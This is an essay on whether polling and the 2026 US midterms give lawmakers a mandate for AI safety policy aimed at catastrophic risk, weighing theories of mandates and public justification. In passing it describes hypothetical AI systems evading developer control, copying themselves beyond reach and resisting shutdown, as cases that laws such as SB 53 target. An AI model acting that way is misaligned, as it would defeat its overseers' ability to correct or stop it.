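# Does public support for AI safety rules give a mandate for policy against catastrophic risk?

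## What a mandate is and which AI policies need one

A political mandate is the authority to carry out a policy because the public has asked for it or voted for it. Politicians claim mandates after elections, and campaigners claim them from polls. Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are an unusual case, because the lawmakers who write them may be guarding against something that many of their supporters do not have in mind. California passed a law in 2025 mainly to prevent disasters, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large majorities of Americans favour rules on AI, but many of them worry chiefly about jobs, their children, electricity bills or the power of technology companies.

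*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September 2026 that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said a week after the November elections that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. So a measure can be very popular and have almost no bearing on how people vote. Whether that popularity authorises officials to act against catastrophic risk depends partly on what "mandate" means.

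### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this loose way. Legislators need a line that a company can check before it starts training a model. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later rounds of training (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, so the law also requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year.

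Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or damage on a very large scale. It is the main target of SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, and the legislature put numbers on it. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

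- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An example would be a model that guided a novice through growing and releasing a dangerous virus, with hundreds of victims. Legislators chose the figure of 50; an earlier draft analysed by a California Assembly committee had 100. The harms that the definition excludes at any figure matter more for the question of mandates. A million redundancies or ten years of rising electricity bills would not count, because no single incident would have killed anyone or destroyed property.

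Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot stop or correct them. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear path back to control. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are, with some thinking them implausible and others thinking they could end in human extinction. SB 53's definition is broader. It applies if a model evades its developer and the deaths or damage follow, even if engineers regain control the next morning.

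Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, against 84% for the economy. Buchanan's 1% is much lower, most likely because the questions took different forms. Pew's respondents rated sixteen issues and could call all of them very important. Buchanan described AI as the bottom "option", which suggests that his respondents had to choose between issues.

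A ground is a person's reason for supporting a measure. One parent may want companies to test chatbots before release because she fears for her teenage son, while her neighbour wants the same thing because he thinks the next model could help someone build a weapon. Both give the pollster the same answer. Organisations can also support the same measure on different grounds. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the supporters of SB 53 included the Service Employees International Union, Tech Oversight California and several groups concerned that AI can go rogue. The union could support the bill without sharing those groups' concern.

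### Three things people mean by a mandate

Officials may have a mandate for a policy because they promised it and voters then elected them. *What Are Elections For?*, a political science paper, sums up this conventional theory as the view that voters turn their preferences into policy by choosing the party whose policies a majority prefers. The classic American case is Andrew Jackson. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, the bank became the main issue in that year's presidential election, and Jackson won. Dahl (1988) recounts in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* that even Jackson's opponents privately took the result for something close to a popular ratification of the veto.

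On election night in 1980, Ronald Reagan's running mate announced mandates for peace, prosperity, hope and much else, after Reagan won 50.9% of the vote. Dahl, a political theorist, uses this example to attack the theory behind such claims. He grants that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the largest number of voters preferred. But the theory also requires that a majority preferred the winner because of his policies and wants him to pursue them, and ballots do not record that.

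Political scientists have often studied mandates as claims that politicians make. In *Presidential Mandates*, Conley argues that presidents claim a mandate when they think they can mobilise voters and Congress behind a major change, and that a mandate is not simply a fact about voters' preferences. In *Mandate Politics*, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2006) count only three American elections since the Second World War (1964, 1980 and 1994) that the media agreed to call mandates. Those elections strongly affected how members of Congress behaved, but the effect soon faded. Belief in a mandate can therefore influence legislation even if voters didn't mean to send a message, which is a reason to use the word carefully.

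The public can also instruct officials on the policy itself, whoever holds office, most clearly through a binding ballot measure. In November 2026 the side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as Mills reports. A town that votes for a moratorium has told its council what to do about building data centres, but not about testing the models that run in them. Without a ballot measure, whether the public can instruct officials depends on what representatives are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, from trustees, who follow their own judgement of what is best. The public can instruct delegates through a poll, but trustees would treat the results as information to weigh in making their own decision.

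Or the public may accept a policy that no candidate promised and no voter asked for. The American response to the hole in the ozone layer is close to a pure example. British scientists published their discovery of the hole in May 1985, six months after Reagan's re-election, so no candidate in that election could have promised to address it. The United States signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits the chemicals responsible, in 1987, and the Senate approved it the next year by 83 votes to 0. Americans never voted on the treaty, and no large movement against it followed. That lack of opposition is most of the evidence that the public accepted the treaty, and it is weaker evidence than a vote, though officials often have nothing better to work with.

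Voters may also not accept a policy that the winning candidate promised. After his re-election, George W. Bush believed that voters had given him a mandate to push private accounts in Social Security, the public pension system. Polls showed otherwise, and his party suffered for the mistake, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No mandate for either Mitt Romney or President Obama*.

Strictly, only the promise and the instruction give a mandate. Acceptance is permissive support, meaning public opinion that lets officials adopt a policy without instructing them to. The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll is at least permissive support. Calling it an instruction requires further argument, since people who agree with a pollster's proposal may never have thought of it before the poll.

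### The measures

Five kinds of measure come up again and again in polls and bills.

- Pre-deployment testing: before a company releases a model, it or an outside body checks the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons, and for dangerous behaviour, such as evading oversight.
- Independent audit: someone whom the company does not control examines whether it has followed its own safety rules.
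- Incident reporting: the company must tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong, within a fixed time.
- Liability: people whom an AI system harms can make the company pay, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care beforehand.
- Slowdown or pause: governments, or companies by agreement, limit the development of more powerful systems for a set period or until some condition holds, for instance until evaluators can judge whether the systems are safe.

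Policies with the same label can be strict or mild. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The law as passed requires much less of large developers, who must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Its reporting rule is firmer. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The strictness of a liability rule depends largely on how closely the harm has to follow from what the company did. At the event Mills describes, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk. The usual reason is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company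 could compensate for a catastrophe of that size.

The political scientist Stanley Kelley's statement of mandate theory, which Dahl quotes, offers a demanding standard for judging whether all five policies need a mandate. It says that, except in emergencies, governments should not make major innovations in policy unless voters have had the chance to consider them at an election. Legislatures pass most laws without giving voters that chance, and few people object, so the rule can only matter for large changes. Incident reporting requires a small number of companies to send a report to a state office. That hardly seems a major innovation, and permissive support seems like plenty. A pause would halt the main business of some of the most valuable companies in the world, so by Kelley's standard it needs much more. Testing falls in between, depending mostly on whether a bad result blocks the release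 or only has to appear in a document.

The exception for emergencies upsets this ordering. A pause is the measure that most needs an election, but its supporters tend to want it because they think there is an emergency, so in their view it is also the measure that can least wait for one. Opponents will object that anyone can claim there is an emergency.

### The positions and the points in dispute

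People who accept all the polling can still disagree about what it authorises. One view is that support for a measure is enough, so if a large majority wants independent safety standards, lawmakers may enact them whatever their supporters' reasons. A second is that a mandate covers only the concerns voters had in mind, so support based on fear of job losses cannot authorise a rule against engineered pandemics. A third is that public support only permits such a policy, and the representatives who adopt it still owe the public their own justification.

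Five points divide them:

1. whether the support is firm, or shrinks when pollsters change the question, mention costs or let opponents make their case;
2. whether supporters fear catastrophe or something else;
3. how much it matters that AI ranks low among the issues on which people vote;
4. whether lawmakers can design a rule for one purpose when its supporters backed it for several;
5. whether legislators who state their purpose openly, and then pass the law, thereby supply the authority that polls do not.

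Most of the evidence on these points comes from American polls, the 2026 midterm elections and the laws of a few US states, so the answers may not apply to other countries. *What Are Elections For?* points out that the conventional theory assumes elections decide which party governs, which seldom happens. Where parties bargain over a coalition after the vote, a campaign promise takes longer to become law and is less certain to do so, and a claim to have been elected on an AI policy would be harder to support than it is in California.

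## The case that support for the measures is enough, whatever the reasons

The argument that support for a measure is enough, whatever its backers' reasons, is that democracies count votes without judging why people cast them. A clerk counting ballots on a data-centre moratorium records only yes or no, and a legislator's vote for a bill counts even if the reason for it is odd. If reasons did count, somebody would have to decide which ones qualified, and that person would have more say over the result than any voter.

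It is also normal for people to support the same law for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have obligations to nature, some because species keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure species may one day yield a medicine. People's reasons for supporting legal protection of labour unions vary in a similar way. If laws had authority only when their supporters agreed on the reasons, neither of these protections would have much, and probably few other laws would. So anyone who makes this objection to AI testing has to explain why AI is a special case.

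A testing rule also works the same way whatever its supporters' reasons. If the law makes a developer check whether its model would help someone produce a nerve agent, the developer runs the same check whether the law's supporters feared nerve agents or disliked technology billionaires. Supporters therefore get what they supported, and the argument depends mainly on this. It holds only if they had this requirement, or something close to it, in mind when they said yes.

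### Claims made after the midterms

Within a month of the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, several writers argued that voters had asked for AI policy, but they disagreed about which policy.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, begins with more than 40 local votes on data centres in ten states, adds exit polls, and concludes that candidates who promised rules on AI won. She then writes that Congress should "most immediately" turn an emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law. The updated version of her own bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a model. The consensus she mentions seems to be among lawmakers. When she describes what the public expects,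 she also lists other things, including who will be responsible if an AI agent hurts someone and whether people's jobs will still exist in five years.

Janet Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) says that a majority of voters took a stand against the technology industry, data centres and monopoly power. She calls this a "powerful mandate" for a public-interest agenda that protects rights as well as safety. That agenda includes steps to prevent catastrophic risk, as part of what she calls a floor. She also differs from Trahan on the order of steps. At a Senate forum in 2023 she argued that Congress should govern AI's current harms and, by doing so, build the ability to guard against loss of control.

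Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, wrote The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*. The line under the headline says that Congress has a mandate to subject AI to stronger oversight, but in the column itself Ramos writes, a little more cautiously, that Democrats have "an opening". She attributes their victory to the cost of living, the war in Iran, corruption and anxiety about AI. One immediate step she wants is a pause in developing the most advanced models until lawmakers have set up a clear liability regime. Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari had gone further the day after the election, calling for a pause and for a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

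Congress could in principle adopt all of these proposals, so they don't contradict one another. But a company required to admit evaluators could still train its next model, which a pause would prevent, so it matters a great deal to the company which of the two the voters authorised.

Anyone who defends these claims by saying that democracies vote on measures and not on motives faces a further difficulty. If motives don't count, the local ballots authorised only limits on building data centres. To get from there to a bill on catastrophic risk, Trahan has to say that the voters meant they were done letting AI companies set the rules. That claim about motives is contestable, since Tom's Hardware attributes the backlash to utility bills, noise and other effects of the sites. The exit polls don't settle it either. One that the law firm Crowell & Moring cites in *Priorities And Prospects For AI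 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor, which combines the two subjects in one answer.

Someone who holds this position consistently should therefore rely on polls that asked about the measures themselves, such as Quinnipiac's finding that 86% favour independent safety standards. A poll has no legal force, but its respondents were at least answering a question about AI companies. The best election evidence would be a winning candidate who had promised a particular measure. Ramos mentions one, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who called for an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before release, but he is only one of a hundred senators.

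### Agreement without a shared theory

This position has theoretical support in Sunstein's (1995) *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, which tries to explain how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. Its main example is a court where several judges have many cases and little time, and may disagree deeply about liberty or equality. So they agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation, no more general than the case requires, and "need not agree on fundamental principle." The agreement is incompletely theorised because the judges accept the result without accepting, or even having, a general theory that leads to it.

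In his 1994 lectures, Sunstein says people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to the driver in front of them, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. He thinks relying on such agreement is a good way to run a legal system as well as a common one, because people can make decisions without attacking each other's deepest commitments.

AI testing seems to fit this pattern. The parent who fears for her son and the neighbour who fears a weapon can agree that a company should test its model without settling which danger is greater. They may even share a narrow reason of the kind Sunstein's judges give each other, for instance that a company should check a dangerous product before selling it. That reason doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

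Sunstein's argument doesn't support the position well enough, though. He defends a way of reaching agreement, and much of his defence rests on the limits of courts. He thinks the idea extends to democratic politics, but he also says that high-level abstractions properly play a large role there. A legislature can spend a year on hearings about what AI safety is for, which a judge with a full docket can't do. More importantly, a judge already has the authority to decide the case before she agrees with her colleagues. Sunstein is explaining how people who have authority can use it together, and that doesn't explain where the authority comes from.

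He also describes the opposite kind of agreement, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Legislators have often created large regulatory agencies this way, by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or should provide "a margin of safety". The agency's staff, who were not parties to the agreement, then have to work out what those words mean.

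A poll result of 86% could reflect either kind of agreement. If people who favour independent safety standards have a fairly definite requirement in mind, their agreement resembles the one about the speed limit. If they have agreed only that somebody independent should make AI safe, it resembles the one about a margin of safety, and whoever writes the standards will make the important decisions.

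### Different reasons or shared ones

Philosophers who write about public justification address authority more directly. They hold that because laws coerce people, imposing them on free and equal citizens requires a justification those citizens could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives this principle, slightly simplified here: a coercive law *L* is justified to a public *P* if and only if every member *i* of *P* has a sufficient reason *R*ᵢ to endorse *L*.

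The main dispute is over the subscript on *R*. Convergence theorists, such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, allow each citizen to have a different reason. The encyclopedia compares this to a trade in which one person gives up apples for bananas and the other does the reverse. Each has a reason to accept, and neither needs to share or even know the other's reason. Consensus theorists, such as Jonathan Quong, hold the more common view that the reasons must be ones all citizens can share.

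Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, argues that convergence respects individual liberty and the differences among reasonable people more than a requirement of shared reasons does. He says such a requirement discriminates against some social groups, including many religious communities, because it excludes their reasons. Quong worries about sincerity, because if unshared reasons can justify a law, politicians can offer people reasons that the politicians themselves think are bad. For example, a senator who wants testing because he fears loss of control of AI might tell a union that testing will save its members' jobs, without believing it.

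Convergence helps the position by allowing a testing law to be justified to the parent, her neighbour and a union for different reasons. But the principle covers every member of the public, and 86% is not everyone. Convergence also makes it harder to justify a law to everyone, because if a citizen's private reasons can count in favour of a law, other citizens' private reasons can count against it. Critics say that hardly any law could then be justified, which philosophers call the empty set objection.

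Gaus replies that people often prefer an imperfect rule to no rule. AI companies may be an example. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party audits as measures that both the large developers and safety advocates already support. This is one politician's impression, but a developer would plausibly prefer one federal audit rule to a different rule in every state. Most developers are much less likely to prefer a compulsory pause to no rule. Convergence therefore supports the milder measures more easily than the strict ones.

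Even the philosophers who come closest to holding that support is enough, whatever the reasons, don't accept just any reason. For Gaus, a reason has to stand up to sustained criticism and new information, and most theorists ask what a citizen would endorse if she were better informed. Suppose a man supports pre-deployment testing because he thinks it will lower his electricity bill. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't affect the price of electricity, so he has no sufficient reason to endorse the law, even though he told the pollster he was in favour.

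Defenders of the position can reply that they never accepted this principle. Legislatures don't wait until every citizen has a sufficient reason, and a majority vote under fair rules is normally enough. This is probably the better reply, but it means that the authority comes from the legislators' vote, and that agreement among citizens with different reasons is welcome but not necessary.

A consensus theorist could accept a testing law against catastrophic misuse even if most people support it out of concern for jobs. She would accept it because everybody has a reason not to die in an engineered pandemic, and citizens can share that reason even if few of them have thought about it. The argument would then be about whether the danger is serious enough to justify the burden on companies, a question on which polls provide very little evidence.

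### Why Rawls's overlapping consensus is a poor fit

The best-known account of agreement for different reasons is John Rawls's overlapping consensus. Rawls asked how a just society could remain stable when its citizens hold different religions and philosophies. He answered that citizens first work out a conception of justice from political values they share, and each then connects it to her own wider outlook. A Catholic and a utilitarian, for example, might both affirm equal basic liberties for different reasons. A society has an overlapping consensus when all the reasonable outlooks in it support the same conception of justice.

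The parent and her neighbour agree on testing, but they don't have an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, because Rawls's citizens agree on a conception of justice. Sunstein says that Rawls is more interested in people who agree on abstractions and disagree about particulars, whereas Sunstein himself is interested in the reverse. A rule about which tests a company must run before release is highly particular, so the neighbours' agreement is the kind Sunstein has in mind.

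The disagreement is also of a different kind. Rawls's citizens disagree about religion, morality and the meaning of life. The parent and her neighbour might go to the same church and vote for the same party but disagree about which harms from AI are likely, and better evidence could settle some of that disagreement.

Rawls also wanted an agreement that people would keep for moral reasons, as opposed to a modus vivendi, which lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. A coalition of unions and AI safety groups might be closer to a modus vivendi. A modus vivendi is acceptable in ordinary politics, but it doesn't have the standing that Rawls gave to an overlapping consensus.

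Rawls may still support the position indirectly. He applied public justification to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, and a testing requirement is hardly either. On his view, an ordinary majority under an acceptable constitution can probably pass one without agreeing on the reasons for it. Gaus and Quong, however, apply public justification to individual laws, so on their views a testing requirement would still need it.

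### An earlier attempt in AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a split among AI researchers. Some worked on near-term problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worked on long-term risks from much more capable systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could cooperate on particular policies without settling which problem mattered more. Such an agreement is appropriate when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to go away soon and some practical question needs an urgent answer.

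One of their examples is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. A researcher focused on near-term risks might want it because criminals could exploit the work or language models could spread misinformation. One focused on long-term risks might want it because of what could follow from developing advanced systems in the open. Their other examples are rules on military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities shape what citizens see and think.

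They also appeal to history. A public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

These are arguments about influence. Stix and Maas assume that a community has more effect on policy when it presents a united front, but they don't claim that a united front gives a policy democratic authority. The groups they discuss are also small enough to meet and work out what a proposal means. Millions of poll respondents can't do that, so the idea is weaker for the public than for researchers.

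Stix and Maas name three drawbacks of their own proposal, and that move makes all of them worse. One is that the agreement may be brittle, because the parties haven't worked out where it ends. Ramos, for example, would lift the pause once a liability regime exists, while someone who wants a pause because nobody can yet tell whether advanced models are safe would keep it until somebody can. They could campaign together for months and then disagree as soon as a liability bill passed.

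The agreement is also a stopgap. People who skip the deeper argument may settle on one policy when a longer discussion would have led them all to prefer another. Workers who back testing out of fear for their jobs might, after more discussion, put their effort into something like Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund, which would tax large companies to pay for labour transitions. Stix and Maas add that others could dispute their proposal's assumption that AI policy is urgent.

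The last drawback is vagueness. They say people can genuinely agree on a certification scheme with specified safety tests, whereas a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development commits nobody to anything. They call an agreement that stays vague a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it hides the disagreement and produces no policy. Ramos's description of the bills in Congress comes uncomfortably close to this. She writes that they all converge on safety, accountability and greater public control, though they differ on the means.

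### How specific the measure has to be

The position therefore depends on whether a measure's backers mean the same thing by it. Gaus offers a usable standard, which is to justify laws at a level narrow enough to show which conduct they permit and forbid, but wide enough to govern classes of behaviour.

"Rules for AI" fails this standard. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed proposals that were before Congress or on their way there in September 2026:

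- the FRONTIER Act, with audits and a power to suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk";
- the AI Kill Switch Act, under which developers would have to keep the means to shut their advanced systems down;
- a planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently;
- the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards institute for guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents.

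A voter who wants rules for AI might welcome all four of these or only one, so knowing that voters want rules doesn't help a legislator choose among them.

The principle that reasons don't matter works for the data-centre ballots as its defenders say it does. A moratorium stops construction whether residents voted for it out of worry about water or about superintelligence, so residents with either worry get exactly what they voted for.

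Independent safety standards fall in between. They could cover whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, or whether a model tries to evade shutdown. If the law covers only the last two, the parent gets independent safety standards, but not the ones she had in mind. She may still be glad of them, since they place little burden on her and might prevent something terrible. Or she may feel cheated, particularly if legislators then treat AI safety as solved. The obvious way to find out is to tell her what the tests cover and ask again.

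The majority is large enough to remain one after losing some support. If 35 of the 86 points in Quinnipiac's poll disappeared once respondents learned what the standards covered, 51% would still be in favour. A large majority doesn't protect a pause in the same way if its supporters disagree about when it should end, because the end date is most of the policy.

Legislators also rarely pass a measure on its own. The FRONTIER Act would block states from making their own rules on incident reporting and outside audits of AI companies, and some experts fear it could therefore do more harm than good, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*. A person who tells a pollster she wants independent standards has not said whether her state should lose the power to set stricter ones. Gaus would have lawmakers justify two rules separately unless the rules interact strongly.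 The audit requirement and the block on state rules do interact, since a federal audit requirement is less useful to a state that already has a tougher one, so a majority for audits cannot simply count as a majority for the bill.

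## The case that a mandate reaches only what voters had in mind

Suppose a woman in a small Ohio town votes for a moratorium on data centres because her electricity costs have gone up. A month later a congressman cites her town's vote in a speech supporting a bill against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. She might like the bill if she read it. But nobody asked her about it, so the congressman is speaking for her when he says she wants it.

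The position that a mandate covers only what voters had in mind treats a mandate as an authorisation, which has limits. A man who authorises his sister to sell his car has not authorised her to sell his house, even if he would agree once she explained that the house is a poor investment. She still has to explain this and get his agreement. Similarly, people who back AI rules to protect their jobs or keep their power bills down have agreed to some regulation, but not to a system built around superintelligence.

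Counting workers who fear for their jobs as supporters of testing AI for bioweapons risks can also work against their interests. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advises an organisation that supports Democratic candidates, heard from younger union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were starting. When the moderator asked how policymakers could respond, Mamo said he didn't think there was a robust set of answers yet. If Congress counted those workers as supporters of such testing, it would use their support and do nothing about their jobs.

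Defenders of this position object to politicians saying that voters asked for a law against catastrophic risk, but they needn't think the law itself is unwise or invalid. They can also accept that a testing rule with fixed content works the same way whatever its backers' reasons. But a regulator makes years of further decisions, such as which dangers to test for first, based on what the law is for. If the law is for preventing catastrophes, the woman in Ohio will have little influence on those decisions.

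### What a vote for a candidate reveals

Dahl made the classic argument for caution in a 1988 lecture, published in 1990 as *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*. He asks how anyone could find out what constituents want, leaving aside whether representatives should act as delegates or trustees. A vote counts the same whether the voter likes the winner's policies, dislikes his opponent or always votes for the same party.

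The gap between how people vote and which policies they prefer can be wide. In an example that Dahl doesn't use, five voters choose between two candidates, X and Y, on three issues. Each votes for the candidate she agrees with on more issues. The table shows whose policy each voter prefers.

| Voter | Economy | Health care | AI rules | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
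| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

A candidate can win an election by three votes to two even though, on each issue, three of the five voters prefer the opponent's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real elections are rarely this extreme, and polls suggest that most Americans do want rules for AI. But the evidence for that comes from the polls, and the election result adds very little to it.

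Stanley Kelley, whose statement of mandate theory Dahl uses, thought surveys could fill the gap, because researchers can ask people why they voted as they did. Dahl accepts this in principle. So no president before 1940 could have defended a claim to a mandate at the time, since 1940 was the first presidential election that researchers analysed systematically with scientific surveys. Their study did not appear until 1948, whereas politicians say what an election means within days. On election day in 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the results an "early tremor" of a bigger AI earthquake, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026).

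Kelley did this analysis for the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Among people who cared about the issues, large majorities supported some of the winners' major policies. But no more than 21% of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason to like Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties. Kelley concluded that neither president's specific claims to a mandate were well supported. He also found that in 1980 a substantial proportion of Reagan's voters were more interested in voting against Jimmy Carter than for Reagan.

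By Kelley's standard, a mandate for AI safety rules would need a stable majority in favour and evidence that many people chose their candidates partly for that reason. Quinnipiac's 86% helps show a majority. On reasons for voting, Buchanan's 1% is far below the 21% that Kelley thought too low, although the two figures come from different questions. The same standard would also deny the new Congress a mandate to protect children from chatbots, so the problem isn't specific to laws against catastrophe. The standard doesn't affect the local votes on data centres, because people there voted on the policy itself.

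### When candidates tell different groups different things

Dahl's problem arises even if every candidate is honest, but Robert Goodin and Michael Saward's *Dog Whistles and Democratic Mandates* (2005) deals with candidates who aren't. A political dog whistle is a message that part of the audience understands and the rest doesn't notice. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, gives the example of George W. Bush, who made a point of opposing the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the Supreme Court held that no black person could be a US citizen. Most listeners found this baffling, since nobody supports the decision. But opponents of abortion understood that he was on their side, because they often discuss Dred Scott alongside Roe v. Wade.

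Goodin and Saward rest their argument on an example that Saul quotes. In it, a conservative party sends racists an encouraging message in code, which its traditional supporters would reject if they understood it. Half of the party's voters choose it purely for the coded message, and half purely for its traditionally decent policies on race. The party wins. Everyone who voted for it knew they were voting for it to govern, so Goodin and Saward say it has a mandate to rule. But it has no policy mandate on race, because the two halves voted for opposite things.

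Saul thinks this is too lenient on the party. Many people vote on a single issue, and if a party misled them about that issue, it can hardly claim they authorised it to govern. Her point probably matters little for AI at present, because so few people vote on AI alone, though it could matter in a very close race.

A coalition for AI rules would fail Goodin and Saward's test if its candidates promised incompatible things to different groups. For example, a candidate might assure construction unions that her AI bill won't slow data centre construction, while telling safety campaigners, in terms only they would recognise, that she means to stop companies training larger models. If she won, she would have the right to govern but no mandate for either version of the bill. Candidates who promise a pause are especially likely to fail the test, because "pause" can mean halting construction or halting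 training, and their audiences may not notice the difference.

A candidate passes the test if she publishes one bill that anybody can read. Suppose the bill requires AI systems to be checked for help with weapons, loss of control and harm to children. A mother votes for the candidate because of the children and a virologist because of the weapons. They care about different parts of the same proposal, as voters do, and neither would feel cheated when it became law. The candidate may even talk to the mother mostly about children, as long as she tells the truth and doesn't hide the rest of the bill.

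The 2026 campaign fits neither case exactly. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, says candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, rising utility bills and children's safety. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for campaigns, likewise emphasised job prospects, local communities, children and the costs of data centres. These were open appeals. But according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report incidents of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, within 48 hours of detecting them.

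Candidates could open this gap without deceiving voters, just by talking more about power bills than about misalignment. Silence can undermine a policy mandate as much as a coded message does. In Saul's version of the argument, a party that won votes by opposing Dred Scott couldn't claim a mandate to ban abortion, because only some of its voters thought they were voting for that. The same would be true if the party had never mentioned abortion, even in code.

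Candidates with a public record have a better claim to a mandate. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won a House seat with help from Public First, a funding group backed by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Wiener's constituents could easily have learned that he wanted to regulate catastrophic risk. But he is one of 435 representatives, and some constituents surely voted for him as a Democrat without knowing about SB 53.

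A good excuse for not telling voters something isn't evidence that they approved of it. *Dog-whistling and democracy* argues that some dog-whistling is a lesser vice than a politics of "zealous candour", and that democracies can't do without it. That argument might excuse a campaigner who fears human extinction but talks only about children and power bills, but it wouldn't show that voters approved of policy against extinction.

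These arguments only partly support the position. Dahl asks whether people chose a candidate because of a policy, and Goodin and Saward ask whether they were all choosing the same policy. Neither argument implies that an unusual reason stops someone from authorising a policy she knowingly wants. If the woman in Ohio had read a testing bill and supported it hoping it would slow down data centres, she would still have authorised it. Her reason matters mainly when it shows that she had a different policy in mind, as when she has voted only on a moratorium and the congressman wants to regulate superintelligence.

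### Resistance to a broad reading of the 2026 vote

*Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, interprets local votes against data centres more broadly than its own account of the voters' worries supports. It says the voters were anxious about power grids, water scarcity and industrial sprawl. In the same paragraph it says the new Congress has a "firm mandate" to regulate the entire technology sector, and it soon moves on to warnings about engineered bioweapons and human extinction.

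Mamo resisted even a narrower inference. Mills writes that Mamo was wary of treating some of the opposition to data centres as a national mandate, because parts of the country want the economic development, and that he thought a national ban would be a bad idea. He works to elect Democrats, so he had a reason to play up the result. He also said that the voters he met weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

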